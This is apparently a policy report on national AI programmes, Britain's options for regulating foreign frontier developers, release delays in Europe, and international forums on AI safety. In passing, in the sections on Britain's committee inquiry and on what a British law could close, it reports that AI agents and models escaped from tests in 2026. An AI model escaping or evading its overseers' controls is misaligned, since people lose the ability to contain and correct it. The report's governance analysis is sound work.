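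Two of these developers presented their models at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Sarvam, a start-up, had trained one with 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen, a university-led consortium, showed a smaller one called Param2. Both models are meant to work in India's 22 officially recognised languages. CNAS lists 11 Indian projects, more than for any other country. Four are infrastructure programmes added in the first half of 2026.

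India's five-year AI budget would have paid for less than two weeks of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### How far behind the models are

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding into one score. In January 2026 LG's K-EXAONE, then the strongest model in the Korean competition, scored 32, while the best American model scored about 50. K-EXAONE's score was about 64% of the American model's, far short of 95%, although a ratio of index points is a crude measure and the ministry uses its own tests. American developers have replaced their top models several times since then. In August CNAS still judged every national model trained from scratch to be far behind the frontier.

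Size helps explain the gap. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A.X K1 is one of the largest, with 519 billion parameters, but it uses only 33 billion of them for each token, and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

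### What changed after the June cutoff

The American ban on foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompted many speeches. Nolan quotes a former French prime minister who compared AI to electricity, a French presidential candidate who wanted a "wake-up call", and a German member of the European Parliament who proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

There is little evidence that governments committed new public money in response to the ban. The European Commission published its €422 billion package for chips, cloud and AI on June 3, nine days before the ban, and had not decided how to pay for it. The gigafactory tender opened on schedule, under a law dating from January. Canada launched a national strategy in June that includes sovereign AI infrastructure, according to the OECD, but ministers had been preparing it since 2025.

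The CNAS count stops at the end of June, too early to show whether the ban increased spending. It lists 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous half-year. The delay to the gigafactory tender is better evidence. Nearly five months after the ban, some European governments had still not completed the budget procedures for a programme they had supported for over a year. The ban has probably made this spending easier for ministers to defend, and larger budgets may follow in 2027, but by early December it had affected politicians' statements much more than their spending.

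### Is the money well spent?

The best reason for a government to pay for domestic AI is continuity of service. A hospital that runs an adequate model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the US government decides, and Ticino's translators show that a model far from the frontier can be good enough for a particular job. Having a domestic fallback also gives a government some bargaining power over its foreign suppliers, because it can refuse a price rise or a contract term it dislikes.

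Neither benefit extends to network defense, the work for which allies most wanted Mythos. Defending a network against an attacker with a frontier model may require a frontier model, and a national model that is a year or more behind is a poor substitute.

Supporting local languages is another popular justification for this funding. It is a fair one, since developers in California have little reason to perfect their models in Kazakh or Maithili, but it mainly justifies collecting good data and adapting an existing model. Only 5% of the new projects in the first half of 2026 were for datasets, while 80% were for infrastructure.

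*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals to applications, and that trying to do so can leave public investment stranded. It recommends "managed interdependence": a government lists its dependencies, reduces the ones it can and spreads the rest among several suppliers. The Tony Blair Institute likewise calls full self-sufficiency too expensive and too slow. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all fund the two think tanks behind *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, and would lose sales if countries built their own systems. The argument against full independence is still sound, but hardly any government is attempting that. It applies less to a $50 million programme that keeps a few ministries running.

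Chips are the weakest point in all these plans. SK Telecom trained its model on Nvidia hardware. According to european.cloud (2026), the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American firms AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. The US government could therefore stop Europe's sites from expanding. National plans tend to overlook such inputs. Liu and Turobov found that public subsidy, datasets, data hosting and standards accounted for about a third of all references to the supply chain in 117 policy documents, while a third of the supply chain's 137 elements were never mentioned.

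Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who spoke to Nolan, would rather see Europe develop smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would be worth the cost of a race. She is probably right about routine office work, but the gap in January was much wider than a few points, and it matters for hard tasks.

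### Chinese models as a cheaper hedge

A government that only wants a fallback model can download an open-weight one for free. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are better than anything a national programme has produced.

Chinese models were almost absent from sovereign AI projects before 2025, but by mid-2026 they were in use in six countries. Alibaba's Qwen is a base for projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer 01.AI helped to build Kazakhstan's national model. The Emirates released K2-Think, a flagship model built on Qwen, only months after announcing a large data-centre project with OpenAI. American models are still more common, and Llama alone appears in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model.

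A country that relies on downloaded weights still depends on the developer for the next version. Chavez reports that Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach, and that Meta judged its new Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. If both stop publishing their best weights, countries that built on Qwen or Llama will have to switch to another base model or let their own models become outdated.

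Other Chinese weights raise the same political and security concerns as DeepSeek's, and using them can disqualify a national champion at home, as Naver found. A government can limit these problems by testing models from several countries and keeping more than one ready to run. This costs little compared with training its own model, but the government has no contract that entitles it to the next release from Alibaba or Meta.

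## Whether a country without a frontier developer can regulate one

A country can fall back on national models and public data centres if a foreign developer withdraws, but it needs a law to have any say over the foreign models that its hospitals and companies use every day. In late 2026, British politicians disagreed over whether the country would lose access to those models if it passed such a law.

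Britain has most of what a regulator needs except power over the developers. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, AI minister Narayan (2026) said AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described British policy as less cautious than the EU's but more willing than America's to address risks. The comparison with America was accurate for about a year. By July 2026 the US government had held back two developers' models, while Britain still had no legal power to do so.

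### The October amendment

On October 12, Narayan told MPs that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He promised a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause major incidents. He also said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect essential services.

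The government tabled its amendment on October 19, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill covers the cyber security of services such as energy, transport and health care, and of the data centres and suppliers they depend on. The amendment would cover AI developers as suppliers. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers. The same could apply if the company uses a product that someone else built on an open-weight model.

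Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems and require it to test its models, wherever it is based. Ministers could impose sanctions on a company that did not comply. When the government introduced the bill in 2025, it proposed maximum fines for serious breaches of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If ministers apply that ceiling to AI developers, it will be higher than the EU's 3%.

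Smith opposes the amendment and reads it broadly. The government says the purpose is more modest, to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Much depends on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. The government has promised to consult industry before writing those rules.

If a British electricity network used Claude to predict faults, Anthropic could become a critical supplier, and officials could order a test of the model. A law firm's use of Claude would not trigger this power, but the firm would benefit from the test if it used the same model. A clause written for essential services could therefore cover most leading models in practice, because their developers sell to all kinds of customers.

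The clause would still be much weaker than release approval. No electricity network depends on an unreleased model, so officials would normally get their powers after the launch.

Smith also objected to the procedure because the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments. She thought this left one day, October 26, for real scrutiny. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

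### The committee's ten gaps

In October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, began an inquiry into AI security risks by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

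The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on November 18. It begins with the economic argument that people and companies will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that escaped agents have damaged that trust. The committee praises AISI but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI sees a model before release or hears about an incident. It also does not settle what happens when AISI thinks a model is unsafe and its developer disagrees.

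The report lists ten gaps in British law and recommends a remedy for each. Several concern information, such as access to models, independent checks of safety claims, evidence before release and compulsory incident reports. Others concern control, since nobody in Britain has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, and the safeguards for training, internal use and open-weight releases are insufficient. The committee also wants the law to define acceptable risks, let injured people claim compensation and protect whistleblowers better.

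The MPs did not think one statute could do all this. They proposed combining targeted regulation with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The main difficulty, which they conceded, is that most of the best models come from companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

A government can always regulate a foreign model indirectly, by regulating the British hospital or bank that uses it and leaving that customer to negotiate with the developer. Another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already criticised this approach in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to these customers, who often have less power and are in a worse position to prevent harm. A single hospital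 has little chance of changing Anthropic's standard contract. The October clause partly addresses this by letting officials approach the developer directly.

### Reynolds's warning and Byrne's reply

On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require independent testing of frontier models before release. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC the problem would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said no country could pass such a law on its own. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) adds that he based this on the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China.

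The Guardian reported that officials feared a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models, which the institute had lost and regained that autumn. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Byrne is right about the law. Parliament regularly sets conditions for foreign companies that serve British customers, and the Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to websites anywhere that have enough British users. Enforcing these conditions is harder. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, 4chan refused to pay. Frontier developers have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does. Anthropic, for example, has a London office and paying British customers, so a court could seize its assets or block its sales.

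Reynolds was wrong if he meant that no country could pass a law alone. South Korea and California have both done so, although neither can stop a launch. His worry about the consequences is more serious, but it also applies to his own government's bill. A developer that would leave Britain to avoid compulsory tests before release might also dislike compulsory tests afterwards. But the October clause does not delay a launch, and by then the developer would have British revenue to protect.

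### How often Europe has had to wait

Developers have kept products out of Britain before. Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in the EU and Britain weeks after its launch elsewhere, and listed delays to products from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Sora became available there at the end of February 2025, about 11 weeks after its launch elsewhere.

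*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, examined 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, developers delayed or never released 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in Britain.

Those percentages come to about 41 models in the EU and 26 in Britain. The study counts 68 cases in total, so it evidently counts a model twice if the developer held it back from both markets. It used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case, and attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or poor support for local languages.

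Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. Britain's data protection law came from the EU and remains similar, yet the EU had more delays. According to GovAI, this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. If that is right, a British regulator could reduce delays from an AI law by publishing clear guidance before the law's duties began.

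Meta accounts for a disproportionate share of the delayed and withheld releases. It delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays were much rarer for the most capable models. Britain never had to wait for a model that was then ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. The EU waited once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 71 days to arrive there as a web app, though European software companies could build on the model from the first day.

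The study's headline figures combine short delays with models that never arrived, and count a minor release the same as a flagship. A rule that delayed a launch everywhere would not appear in them, because the launch would have been late in the United States too. The authors call their judgements about causes tentative.

The researchers also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

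Smith's claim, based on the 7%, that regulation "is already delaying British access to frontier models" was out of date by 2026. In the first five months of that year, developers neither delayed nor withheld any public model from Britain or the EU, though they restricted a few models to selected organisations. In June, American export controls removed Anthropic's best models. GovAI concludes that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation.

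The study therefore gives Reynolds only limited support. It shows that developers hold back products because of local law, but rarely their best ones. It can't show how they would respond to a compulsory safety test, because none of the rules that caused these delays required one.

### The Brussels effect

Some governments have seen foreign companies adopt their rules worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. The EU market is large and separate versions of a product are costly, so companies often apply EU rules everywhere, without the EU having to persuade other governments to copy its law.

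Bradford set out five conditions. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. What it regulates must be unable to move elsewhere, and companies must find it cheaper or easier to sell one version of a product than several.

| Condition | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | About 450 million people | About 69 million people |
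| Capacity to enforce | Legal powers since August 2026, but a small staff | Strong testing institute without legal powers |
| Will to make strict rules | Strict rules in force, with some postponed | Committee in favour, business secretary against |
| Target that cannot move | Yes for sales, no for training | The same |
| One version cheaper than several | Yes for most testing, no for launch dates | The same |

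Customers cannot easily move to escape a rule. A developer that sells to a British hospital has to meet British conditions whether its engineers work in London or San Francisco. It can avoid rules on training more easily, because it can train a model in another country and then sell it in Britain.

Developers can easily avoid a country's copyright law by training their models abroad. In autumn 2026 Narayan claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer at CMS who said Narayan was "overstating the position". Copying without a licence exposes a developer to civil claims, but it is unlikely to be a crime. The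 law also does not apply to training abroad. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain for training on its pictures, then dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place there.

The fifth condition gives mixed results. A frontier model is so expensive to train that no developer wants to train a separate one for Britain. If a rule requires a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the developer tests the one model it has and can show the results to every government. If the test exposes a flaw, the developer will usually fix it for everybody. A rule that changes the model itself is likely to spread.

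Developers can easily launch a product on different dates in different countries. As the GovAI data show, a developer can release a product in New York and withhold it in London for three months. It can also add a filter or remove a feature only for users in Britain. A British law would apply to users in Britain whatever their nationality, and developers already block whole countries.

Frontier models therefore meet the conditions better for tests and documents than for access. Britain's market is probably too small to set a worldwide standard alone, but Britain can use one that developers already follow. For example, a British law that accepted the safety report a company had written for the EU would add very little work.

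### When a developer stays in a market

A simple condition describes the developer's choice. It releases a model in a country if

**R > C + E**

where R is the revenue it expects there after the cost of serving customers, C is the cost of complying with the country's rules, and E is any cost the rules impose elsewhere. R is net of running costs because a developer that spends most of its British income on electricity and chips has less to lose by leaving.

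The developer can apply the British rule worldwide, at cost W, or make a separate version for Britain, at cost V. It will choose the cheaper option, so E is the smaller of W and V. The numbers below are invented and are in millions of pounds a year.

| Invented rule | R | C | W | V | C + E | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain requires a safety test | 800 | 40 | 100 | 150 | 140 | Applies the rule worldwide |
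| Britain requires a very strict filter | 800 | 40 | 1,200 | 150 | 190 | Makes a British version |
| Britain requires changes to training | 800 | 40 | 1,200 | 900 | 940 | Stays out of Britain |
| The EU requires the same changes | 8,000 | 40 | 1,200 | 900 | 940 | Makes an EU version |

In the first case, a British test shapes the model released everywhere, much as Bradford described, because delaying and adapting the British release would cost the developer more than making every release pass. In the second, the strict filter annoys customers, so the developer uses it only in Britain. In the third, the changes to training are so expensive that the developer withholds the model from Britain, as Reynolds fears, although the EU could require the same changes and still get the model.

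The cost of complying with a country's rules depends little on the size of its market, so small countries are in the weakest position to regulate foreign developers. If a developer could earn only £20 million in revenue from a country, a required test costing £40 million would keep it out even if it had no other costs.

A developer can also enter late. At £800 million a year, each month of delay costs it about £67 million. If a compulsory test took a month and the developer never recovered the lost sales, the total cost in the first case would rise from £140 million to £207 million. The developer would still sell in Britain, but the condition omits the harm to British customers from waiting, which could be large if attackers elsewhere already had the model.

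Reynolds would need to argue that compulsory testing belongs in the third row, which seems unlikely for a test alone. The leading developers already test their models for the EU, and mostly did so for AISI without a law requiring it. They might worry more about precedent. If 15 other countries each demanded their own version of the British test, at £40 million apiece, the extra £600 million would bring the total cost to £740 million, almost as much as the developer earns in Britain. But leaving Britain would save the extra £600 million only if it stopped the other countries from passing their laws.

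### When the home government decides

The condition assumes that the developer is free to choose, but a foreign release needs the home government's permission as well as a profit. In June 2026 Anthropic did not have that permission, so it could not have brought Fable 5 back to Britain however much revenue it stood to earn there.

The home government can also change the developer's calculation without banning anything. In September the American administration was asking developers not to give AISI their models before release, and *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) recounts that AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. This broke no rule, because no British law required developers to give AISI each model before release. If one had, Anthropic would have had to defy Washington, break British law or keep the model out of Britain. If it expected American retaliation to cost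 even £1 billion, it would have given up the £800 million of British revenue in the example.

This is a better reason for Reynolds's caution than the cost of testing. But it doesn't fully support his policy, because AISI lost access under the voluntary system too. A legal duty might have helped a developer that wanted to cooperate, by giving it a reason to ask the administration for an exception. Nobody has tried this with a frontier model, so the effect is hard to predict.

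Careful timing could avoid some of the conflict. A law could require AISI to test a model before it goes on sale in Britain, but not before its American launch. American agencies would still see the model first, and British customers would wait for AISI to finish. Ministers would have to decide whether the information justified a few weeks' delay. They could also let sales begin immediately and require the test within a fixed period, as the October clause may do for essential services.

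### Which gaps a British law could close

A British law could do much more about some of the committee's ten gaps than others. Incident reports would be among the easiest measures to require. A developer already has to investigate a serious incident for its own purposes and often report it to the EU or California, so sending a copy to London would take little extra work. Britain could also let injured people sue a developer in British courts and protect whistleblowers in the developer's London office, neither of which requires early access to a model.

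A power to halt a model would be useful, but it would only stop sales in the regulator's own country. If a British regulator ordered a developer to stop selling a model in Britain, a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British bank, and the bank's own security team would lose access to it.

The case for a power to halt is stronger for defects that harm a product's users than for cyberattacks. If a medical model began to give dangerous advice, a ban on British sales would protect British patients even if no other country acted.

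A country without a frontier developer mostly cannot regulate training and internal use. OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped from tests in summer 2026, before any British sale that a regulator could have blocked. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, because Britain could regulate what its researchers do in London. But strict rules on internal use would give Google a reason to move that work to California, and if it did, Britain would lose both the jobs and the oversight.

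Models with open weights are the hardest to regulate. Britain could forbid a power company to use a Chinese model that had failed a safety test, but copies would still circulate, and the people most likely to misuse the model would be the least likely to obey the ban. Smith's reading of the October clause has the same problem. A developer in Beijing that gives its weights away and has no British office has little reason to let British officials inspect its model, so in practice the sanction would fall on the power company.

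### What developers ask for and what they do

Reynolds's argument depends on developers refusing to accept British rules, but most of them say they want regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy proposals of five companies. The proposals differ most over whether anyone should be able to stop a release. The last column of the table below compares each proposal with the company's conduct.

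| Company | What it proposes | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that can test models and block a release with a significant risk of catastrophe | Signed the EU code and backed California's law, but by one official's account released Fable 5 after the administration asked it to wait |
| OpenAI | CAISI as the central testing body, without saying whether it could stop a release | Signed the EU code, and held back GPT-5.6 when asked but opposed making this permanent |
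| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers certify their own models | Signed the EU code |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and the data centres that train them, in a 2023 document | Signed the EU code |
| Meta | No review before release, but government access during training | Refused to sign the EU code and held back about a quarter of its releases in the EU |

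Meta has been the most consistent. It argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month", and it has been the quickest to withhold its products where it disliked the rules. Anthropic's record is mixed, although its proposal would impose stricter requirements on it than any current American law does. Pielemeier and colleagues also note that Anthropic wants assessors assigned at random so that companies cannot pick friendly ones.

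OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted the most. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the company openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency that May, and about a week later said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still sells in the EU. The American agency was only a proposal, which OpenAI could help design, while the AI Act was already a bill with duties that might apply to ChatGPT.

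On December 8, 2026, Microsoft president Brad Smith urged governments to put legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities, including those that could break encryption or threaten critical infrastructure, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Says Some AI Is Too Dangerous for Private Firms* (2026). He wants national laboratories to control some of this work. An importing country would then have to deal with a foreign government, which it can't regulate, instead of a foreign company that it can partly regulate.

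Most of these proposals concern American institutions, and a company's support for a strong regulator in Washington is weak evidence of how it would treat one in London. A single national agency might spare a developer from dozens of state laws, whereas a British regulator would add another set of requirements. Large developers may also favour rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford.

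Italy is a closer test because it has no frontier developer and fewer people than Britain. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and adding an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. It made these changes rather than leave the market, and some of them applied outside Italy. But the Italian regulator was enforcing an EU-wide law, so OpenAI could expect similar demands from other EU countries even if it left Italy.

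## What the differences do to international agreement

Italy could make OpenAI change ChatGPT partly because other EU countries were likely to ask for the same changes. Most governments don't have the support of a bloc like the EU, and each has to guess what the others will demand from the same developers.

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms that can relocate. If each government relaxes its rules because it expects the others to do so, all of them can end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. This is usually called a race to the bottom.

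### A game between two allies

Suppose two allied countries each decide whether to require independent testing of a frontier model before it goes on sale. The scores below are invented and reflect everything a government cares about here, including safety, investment and early access. Country A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B requires testing | B waives testing |
|---|---|---|
| A requires testing | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
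| A waives testing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If country B requires testing, country A gets 3 by requiring it too and 4 by waiving it, because developers then launch and invest in A first. If B waives testing, A gets 1 by requiring it and 2 by waiving it. A does better by waiving testing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both waive it and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both required it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to require testing does not solve it, because each country still gains by breaking the promise.

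If each country accepts the other's test results, developers take one test instead of two and the regulators learn from each other, so joint testing is worth 4 to each country. If A alone waives its test, that is worth only 3 to A, because a developer that has to pass B's test anyway saves little by skipping A's.

| | B requires testing | B waives testing |
|---|---|---|
| A requires testing | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
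| A waives testing | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both countries test, neither gains by stopping, so an agreement to test is stable once they reach it. But if one country waives testing, the other does better by waiving it too, so the bad outcome, in which neither tests, is also stable.

A's choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B testing. Testing gives A an average payoff of 4p + (1 − p) and waiving gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), so testing is better only if p is above one half. A government that thinks its ally will probably back out will waive, even though both countries would prefer joint testing. A law already in force or a working test laboratory can help, because it gives the ally a reason to think the country that has it is more likely to test.

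Countries can cooperate even in the first game if they play it repeatedly. Suppose the two countries choose again every year, and B will test until A waives and then never test again. By waiving, A gains one point this year and loses one point in every later year. If A values each year's points at a fraction d of the previous year's, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d). This is at least 1 when d is at least one half, so A then gains nothing overall by waiving. A minister who expects to leave office soon may have a d below one half.

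### Where the model fails

The two countries in the game are equals, but the United States is far stronger than its allies. The three leading developers are based there, so its government can change the other players' scores. Suppose it takes 2 points from any ally that insists on testing, for example by delaying that ally's access to new models. Joint testing is then worth 2 to each ally, while waiving alone is still worth 3, so the agreement collapses, as it would with any penalty above one point. In September 2026 the United States put this kind of pressure on Britain by asking developers to keep new models from AISI, although AISI's tests were voluntary and the administration soon reversed its position.

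The allies have no comparable leverage over the United States. OpenAI will not move its laboratory to London if Britain waives testing, so American officials have little reason to match a British rule. They worry more about China and attacks on American networks.

The game also probably overstates the reward for waiving, since Anthropic opened offices in Paris, Munich and Seoul despite legal duties there. If being the only one to waive were worth 2.5 in the first game, joint testing would be stable even without shared results.

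A country can also benefit from tests it does not require. When British testers find a flaw, the developer usually fixes the model for everyone, so other countries get a safer model without paying for a laboratory or antagonizing the developer. Governments would therefore be tempted to leave testing to others even if no firm relocated because of a rule. But a country with strict tests can still suffer an attack involving a model that someone else released untested.

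Governments have more to decide than whether to test models. The American and British governments both test models, and their dispute in September was about who would test first and who could see the results.

### What the forums bind anyone to do

Governments can discuss a common approach in many forums, but hardly any of these can oblige a country to do anything about frontier models.

| Forum | United States | China | Obligation concerning frontier models |
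|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Member | Not a member | None |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Took part, but refused to sign the Paris statement | Took part | None for governments; voluntary promises from companies |
| Network of national AI institutes | Member | Not a member | None; members choose whether to join shared tests |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Voted against appointing the panel | Supporter | None |
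| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024 | Has not signed | General duties to protect rights, for countries that ratify |
| G20 | Member | Member | None |

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), from the Évian summit in June, has one paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, asked a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph does not mention foreign access to American models. Elsewhere, in a passage mainly about energy and farm supplies, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The United States endorsed that sentence five days after barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

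B.T. noted that the G7 has no formal powers, so a country that ignored the whole statement would face no penalty. Bitter (2026) is more favourable in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, arguing that Évian produced fewer digital commitments than earlier summits but made up for it in substance. He quotes a further pledge to work on common standards for assessing AI models. He also found that the other members wanted both to cooperate with the United States and to depend on it less. The guest list supports this finding, since France invited the heads of Mistral, Canada's Cohere and other smaller developers alongside those of the three leading developers, all American-owned.

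The G7's digital ministers went a little further at an online meeting on October 20. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes a statement by the French chair that calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. Because four separate G7 channels (digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and foreign ministries) now handle parts of the problem, the ministers also considered setting up a new high-level group, but they did not decide to do so.

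The ministers preferred to build on existing work, such as the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers report how they follow a code of conduct. The number of organisations reporting rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026. These reports make companies easier to compare, but filing is voluntary.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The promise had no legal force, but the EU's code and California's law later let regulators check such frameworks, so a voluntary promise can lead to law. The later summits, in Paris and Delhi, gave more attention to investment and wider use of AI. In Paris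 in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

The national AI institutes formed their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea. They have run joint tests, mainly to learn how choices such as the language or the test settings change a model's results. Shared testing would require this technical work, but the network cannot make developers hand over models or members share their findings. It also did not stop the quarrel between two of its founders over AISI.

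The UN's forums include China and most developing countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose reports are not supposed to prescribe policy, and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe China's efforts to lead international AI governance through three initiatives between 2023 and 2025. They fear that Chinese standards will spread with China's cheap open-weight models, making exports easier for Chinese firms and costlier for American ones. They concede that China's diplomacy may be mostly for show, but want the United States to take part to shape the outcome. China has also worked outside the UN, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

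The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only treaty on the list. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires members to ensure that AI is used consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities directly but lets each member choose how to deal with private companies, and members need not apply it to national security. It contains no test that a frontier model must pass. The treaty binds a country only after ratification, and Britain, which signed on the first day, had not ratified it by mid-November 2026.

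### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister in the summer of 2026, promised in September to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to champion global AI rules. He said that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026).

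He gave more detail on November 30, in evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee and in a letter to it (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). He wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
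- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A government could write the middle two guardrails into an agreement fairly easily, because it can see whether a report arrived or an assessor got access. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. Nobody could easily prove that a country had broken the last guardrail, and officials who disagree about who the bad actors are could all claim to respect it. The American ban in June treated every foreigner as a potential risk. None of the guardrails promises allies access to a model.

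Burnham's change of tone followed a letter from AISI, parts of which he read to the committee. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister said some developers had also told him governments needed to intervene. Byrne, the MP questioning him, was less confident that developers would cooperate. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work.

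The G20 is a better place than the G7 for a global agreement because it includes China, India, South Korea and Brazil as well as the United States. But it works by consensus, so any member can weaken the text, and its declarations are not binding. President Trump had publicly opposed global AI regulation eleven days before Burnham spoke. Burnham used Trump's word, "guardrails", so that they would be "talking the same language".

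Timing is another difficulty. The government hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit in November 2027 and has put this ahead of a dedicated British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Anthropic forecast in June that other developers would match Mythos before then. Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start earlier. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, giving other governments specific proposals to accept or reject. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) doubts that the prime minister will keep to his timetable, based on his first four months in office.

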